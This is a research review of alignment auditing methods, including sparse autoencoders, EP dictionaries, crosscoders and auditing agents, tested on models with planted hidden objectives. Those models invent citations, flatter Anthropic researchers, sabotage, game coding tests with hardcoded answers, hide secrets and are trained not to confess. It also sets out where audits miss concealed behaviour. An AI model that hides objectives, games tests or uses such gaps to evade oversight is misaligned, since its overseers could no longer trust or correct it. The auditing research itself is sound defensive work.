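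Four teams are too few to isolate the contribution of any one tool. The interpretability part of the audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on this model's own activations, using text that included the synthetic documents. Its training data therefore included many descriptions of the flaws the auditors were looking for. An outside auditor wouldn't have those documents, and descriptions of these flaws would be far rarer in ordinary web text.

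Some methods that need no activations also revealed information about the flaws. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed such information. When they had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At those rates, an auditor needs 249 samples of the first kind or 25 of the second for a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, and must still recognise it.

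Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they had also trained the model not to confess, both sampling methods revealed almost nothing. They then tried a ready-made autoencoder from Goodfire, trained on chat conversations with the unmodified Llama. They added up each latent's activity at the start of the model's replies and inspected the 20 most active latents. One was active on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote.

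This used no new construction tokens and required reading only 20 latents. However, the prompts came from the dataset used to train the behaviour, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. In the unmodified model, the latent was mostly active on technical text such as chemistry, so its usual description might not have made an auditor suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

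Language models can also conduct audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability that solved the original game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, at least one of just ten would succeed about 75% of the time, so either the runs tended to miss the same things or it was hard to pick the right finding from the pool.

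### Secret words

The Taboo models give researchers more cases to count. Each one plays a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The training conversations don't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints in them.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 such models from Gemma 2 9B and tried to read the word from layer 32. One method was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. The other used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents and selected those with the highest average activity over a reply. Each model answered ten prompts.

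Rumbelow built an EP dictionary for each of 21 Taboo models from 500 transcripts of the game, also at layer 32. The activations came only from the two formatting tokens that begin each of the model's turns. Rumbelow then ran the original Gemma model on the same transcripts and kept the regions that contained activations from the Taboo model but none from the original. To label a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by how similar its embedding was to the region's average direction.

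In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four words, and in 12 it came first. For "book" and "song", the top words were only related to the secret word, such as "novels" and "musicians". Rumbelow judged these close enough by hand, which gives the total of 19. The models for "rock" and "salt" had no such region. The table gives the share of models for which each method's list contained the secret word itself.

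| Method | Replies or transcripts per model | Words on the list | Secret word on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, top latent per reply | 10 | up to 10 | 35% |
| Logit lens, top word per reply | 10 | up to 10 | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five per reply | 10 | up to 50 | 55% |
| Logit lens, top five per reply | 10 | up to 50 | 75% |
| EP, top four words of two regions | 500 | 8 | 62% |
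| EP, top four words of every new region | 500 | up to 484 | 81% |
| Another language model, guessing from the hints | 10 | up to 10 | 95% |

An auditor who didn't know the word would do worse than 17 out of 21. Rumbelow selected the regions without using the word, but then searched all of them for it. The dictionaries had between 42 and 121 regions, so the full list could contain hundreds of words. The row with two regions is a fairer measure, because it includes only the two in which the Taboo model's activations most outnumber the original's. In that row, the word was found for 13 models.

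That is still better than the autoencoder's 35% from a list of similar length, but EP used more text and could compare each model with the original. Neither study gave the autoencoder the same advantages. Some of the text may also be duplicated. Rumbelow lists the size of one region for each of the 21 models, and every size is a multiple of five, which suggests that each prompt was used for five transcripts. Since the activations come from just before the reply, they would be identical for all five, leaving about 100 distinct inputs.

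EP needed far fewer construction tokens than the autoencoder. Even if each transcript had 1,000 tokens and both models processed all of them, EP would have used a million tokens per Taboo model, compared with 4 billion for a Gemma Scope dictionary of this width. However, the logit lens needs no dictionary, and the most successful method used only the hints. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from outputs would work as well on a model that conceals an objective.

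EP's result also depended on the layer. The secret word "gold" ranked first at layers 32 and 36, but below 20,000th at layer 20 and below 89,000th at layer 40. The earlier study had found that layer 32 often reveals the secret word. An auditor of an unfamiliar model might have to build dictionaries at several layers, and would also need a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

Training can make a Taboo model's secret word unusually easy to read from its activations. In an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the models trained only on the game and on refusals to reveal the word. This biased their activations towards the word and made methods that read activations unrealistically effective. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, but only for three words, so most of Rumbelow's 21 models probably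 lack this correction.

### When the model doesn't use its secret

Reading the corrected models' activations still helped when the models were giving hints. A small language model acting as auditor guessed the word from a single reply 42.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 84.7% with words derived from the most informative latents, and to 84.0% with the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues found those latents by multiplying each latent's average activity by log(1/d), where d is the fraction of ordinary tokens on which it is active. A latent with an average activity of 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2.8, while one with an average of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 13.8.

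The results differed when the auditor asked for the secret directly and the model usually refused. These tests also included models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and models that know the user's gender but deny it. The score for the coded instruction is the similarity, from 0 to 100, between the true instruction and the best of five guesses. The other scores are percentages of correct guesses, and chance is 50% for gender.

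| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words from the autoencoder's latents | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Descriptions of the autoencoder's latents | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A reply that the auditor began | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

In the last row, the auditor wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method needs no activations, and it revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time.

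Cywiński and colleagues explain the low scores for the secret word by noting that a model can refuse without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the word at that moment. If so, training the dictionary on more text would not help. The auditor needs prompts that make the model use what it is hiding, as Rumbelow's transcripts of the guessing game did.

### AuditBench

AuditBench tests auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

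A language model agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model grades at least one guess as correct. The agent runs 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many text openings, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On average, the five tools that use activations helped only on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

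The autoencoder tool used little data. It was another ready-made Goodfire dictionary, so building it took no new tokens, and the agent received latents from only 50 general prompts. A language model filtered out latents for syntax, as well as text positions where the active latents had no common theme. The prompts were the same for every planted behaviour, so a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might not have affected any of them. The poor result therefore applies to this particular use of a dictionary, and a dictionary trained on the modified models or run on more varied text could do better.

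The autoencoder did seem to help with one model, which was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent detected this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in less than 1% of such comparisons, but the chance of seeing at least one such gap among 56 models would be up to one in three. With each of three other tools, the agent detected the scepticism in 14 or 15 runs.

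In another case, a model wrote code that returned the expected answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed the right latents, which were for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the behaviour.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed does not need the entries that describe both versions equally well. Rumbelow removed them by discarding regions that contained activations from the original model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It instead learns one dictionary for both versions. For each token, its encoder computes a single list of latent values from the activations of both models. Each latent has one decoder direction per model. If the direction for the original model has almost no length, the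 latent may represent something that fine-tuning added.

Training a crosscoder requires running every token through both models, so training on 300 million tokens takes 600 million tokens of forward passes. A crosscoder also compares only the two models it was trained on, so comparing the original with another checkpoint means training a new one, but EP can assign another model's activations to an existing dictionary, as Rumbelow did with the original Gemma.

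The sparsity penalty can make an old concept look new. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.04 to the original's, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times each reconstructed contribution. The crosscoder minimizes this loss by subtracting 0.05 from each contribution, stopping at zero. It therefore reconstructs 0.95 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original, though both have the concept. More training text doesn't remove this error, because these values minimize the loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of problem.

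Comparing two models doesn't always require a trained dictionary. In another 2025 study, Minder and colleagues had a language model agent examine the differences between the activations of two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. Results from tests with planted behaviours may not apply to other behaviours, however, because training on one narrow subject changes a small and readable part of the activations, whereas a habit that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely.

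### Audits of models before release

A 2026 test by Anthropic suggests that auditing tools that succeed on fine-tuned models may not help in other cases. Language models predicted a target model's behaviour from transcripts, and some could also query its activations up to five times. The three tools used for these queries had each helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, but none led to better predictions than the transcripts alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools did sometimes provide relevant information. For example, one correctly indicated that the target was choosing a random integer between two limits, which helped the predictor explain an error.

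*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. Because the test included only three sabotaging models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Those models had also not learned to hide their behaviour, so the result doesn't apply to models that conceal it.

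Developers publish the results of such audits in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used auditing agents to look for scheming, self-preservation and situational awareness. It later released one of its tools, Petri, which turns short instructions into long conversations with the model. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5. These audits use prompts and transcripts instead of construction tokens, and don't need access to activations.

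### A budget for one audit

Suppose an auditor suspects 20 behaviours and has 144 labelled texts of 128 tokens for each, as in AxBench. The auditor fits or selects a detector for each behaviour, then runs all 20 on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens. The labelled texts take about 370,000 tokens and the conversations 5 million. The table adds the construction tokens and assumes the auditor repeats the work for five checkpoints, with a new dictionary each time except in the second row.

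| Method | Selection labels | Fitting labels | Tokens, one checkpoint | Tokens, five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0 | 2,880 | 5.4 million | 27 million |
| Sparse autoencoder, ready-made | 2,880 | 0 | 5.4 million | 27 million |
| EP | 2,880 | 0 | 9.0 million | 45 million |
| Sparse autoencoder, 50 million construction tokens | 2,880 | 0 | 55 million | 277 million |
| Sparse autoencoder, 4 billion construction tokens | 2,880 | 0 | 4.0 billion | 20 billion |

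Construction accounts for less than half of EP's total, because the 10,000 conversations use more tokens than construction does. The ready-made autoencoder may miss whatever is new in a later checkpoint.

The number of labels can also grow with the number of checkpoints. The auditor can reuse labels that describe a text, such as whether it mentions a certain law. But if the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether a reply flatters the user, each checkpoint produces new replies that need new labels, and five checkpoints need 14,400. If each detector flags 1% of harmless conversations, the auditor also has about 2,000 flags to check per checkpoint.

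An auditor who has no specific suspicions about a model has to interpret the whole dictionary. At 200 judgements per description, a dictionary of 5,796 EP regions needs about 1.2 million judgements, and one of 16,384 latents needs about 3.3 million. If a comparison with an earlier checkpoint leaves only 50 new entries to interpret, 10,000 judgements are enough. In such an audit, this reduction may matter more than the difference in how many tokens the two dictionaries take to build.

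### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the auditor checks every flag and finds no real case in n conversations. With a perfect detector, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If the detector catches only a fraction s of the cases, the limit becomes

3 / (s × n)

For 10,000 conversations, the limit is about one in 3,300 with a perfect detector and one in 1,700 with a detector that misses half the cases.

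The auditor has to estimate s, the share of positive texts the detector catches, from labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. If the detector catches 30 of 36 positive test texts, the estimate is 83%, but the true value could be as low as about 70% at 95% confidence. Using 70% gives a limit of one in 2,300. Each of the two steps can fail 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

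Ruling out rarer behaviour takes much more text. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, with s at 70%, the auditor needs about 4.3 million conversations without a case. At 500 tokens each, that is 2.1 billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as EP uses to build its dictionary. The choice of dictionary therefore has little effect on the total amount of text needed, unless the auditor trains a new autoencoder on billions of tokens.

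The calculation assumes that the detector works as well on the hidden behaviour as on the test texts, which can be badly wrong. In the Taboo tests, the methods that read activations worked well on hints and hardly at all on refusals. If s is really 3%, the limit for 10,000 conversations is one in 100. The conversations also have to include the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. For example, one AuditBench model praises only Anthropic researchers, and no number of conversations would reveal this unless some of the users claimed to be Anthropic researchers.

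Tests on planted behaviours give a rough estimate of the miss rate for open-ended audits, which have no single detector whose miss rate the auditor can measure. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and the auditor can dismiss wrong guesses, then an audit that uses only conversation and finds nothing lowers that chance only to 6.7%, because such audits missed the behaviour in 64.5% of runs. An audit that uses the best tool and finds nothing lowers it to 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to 8%.
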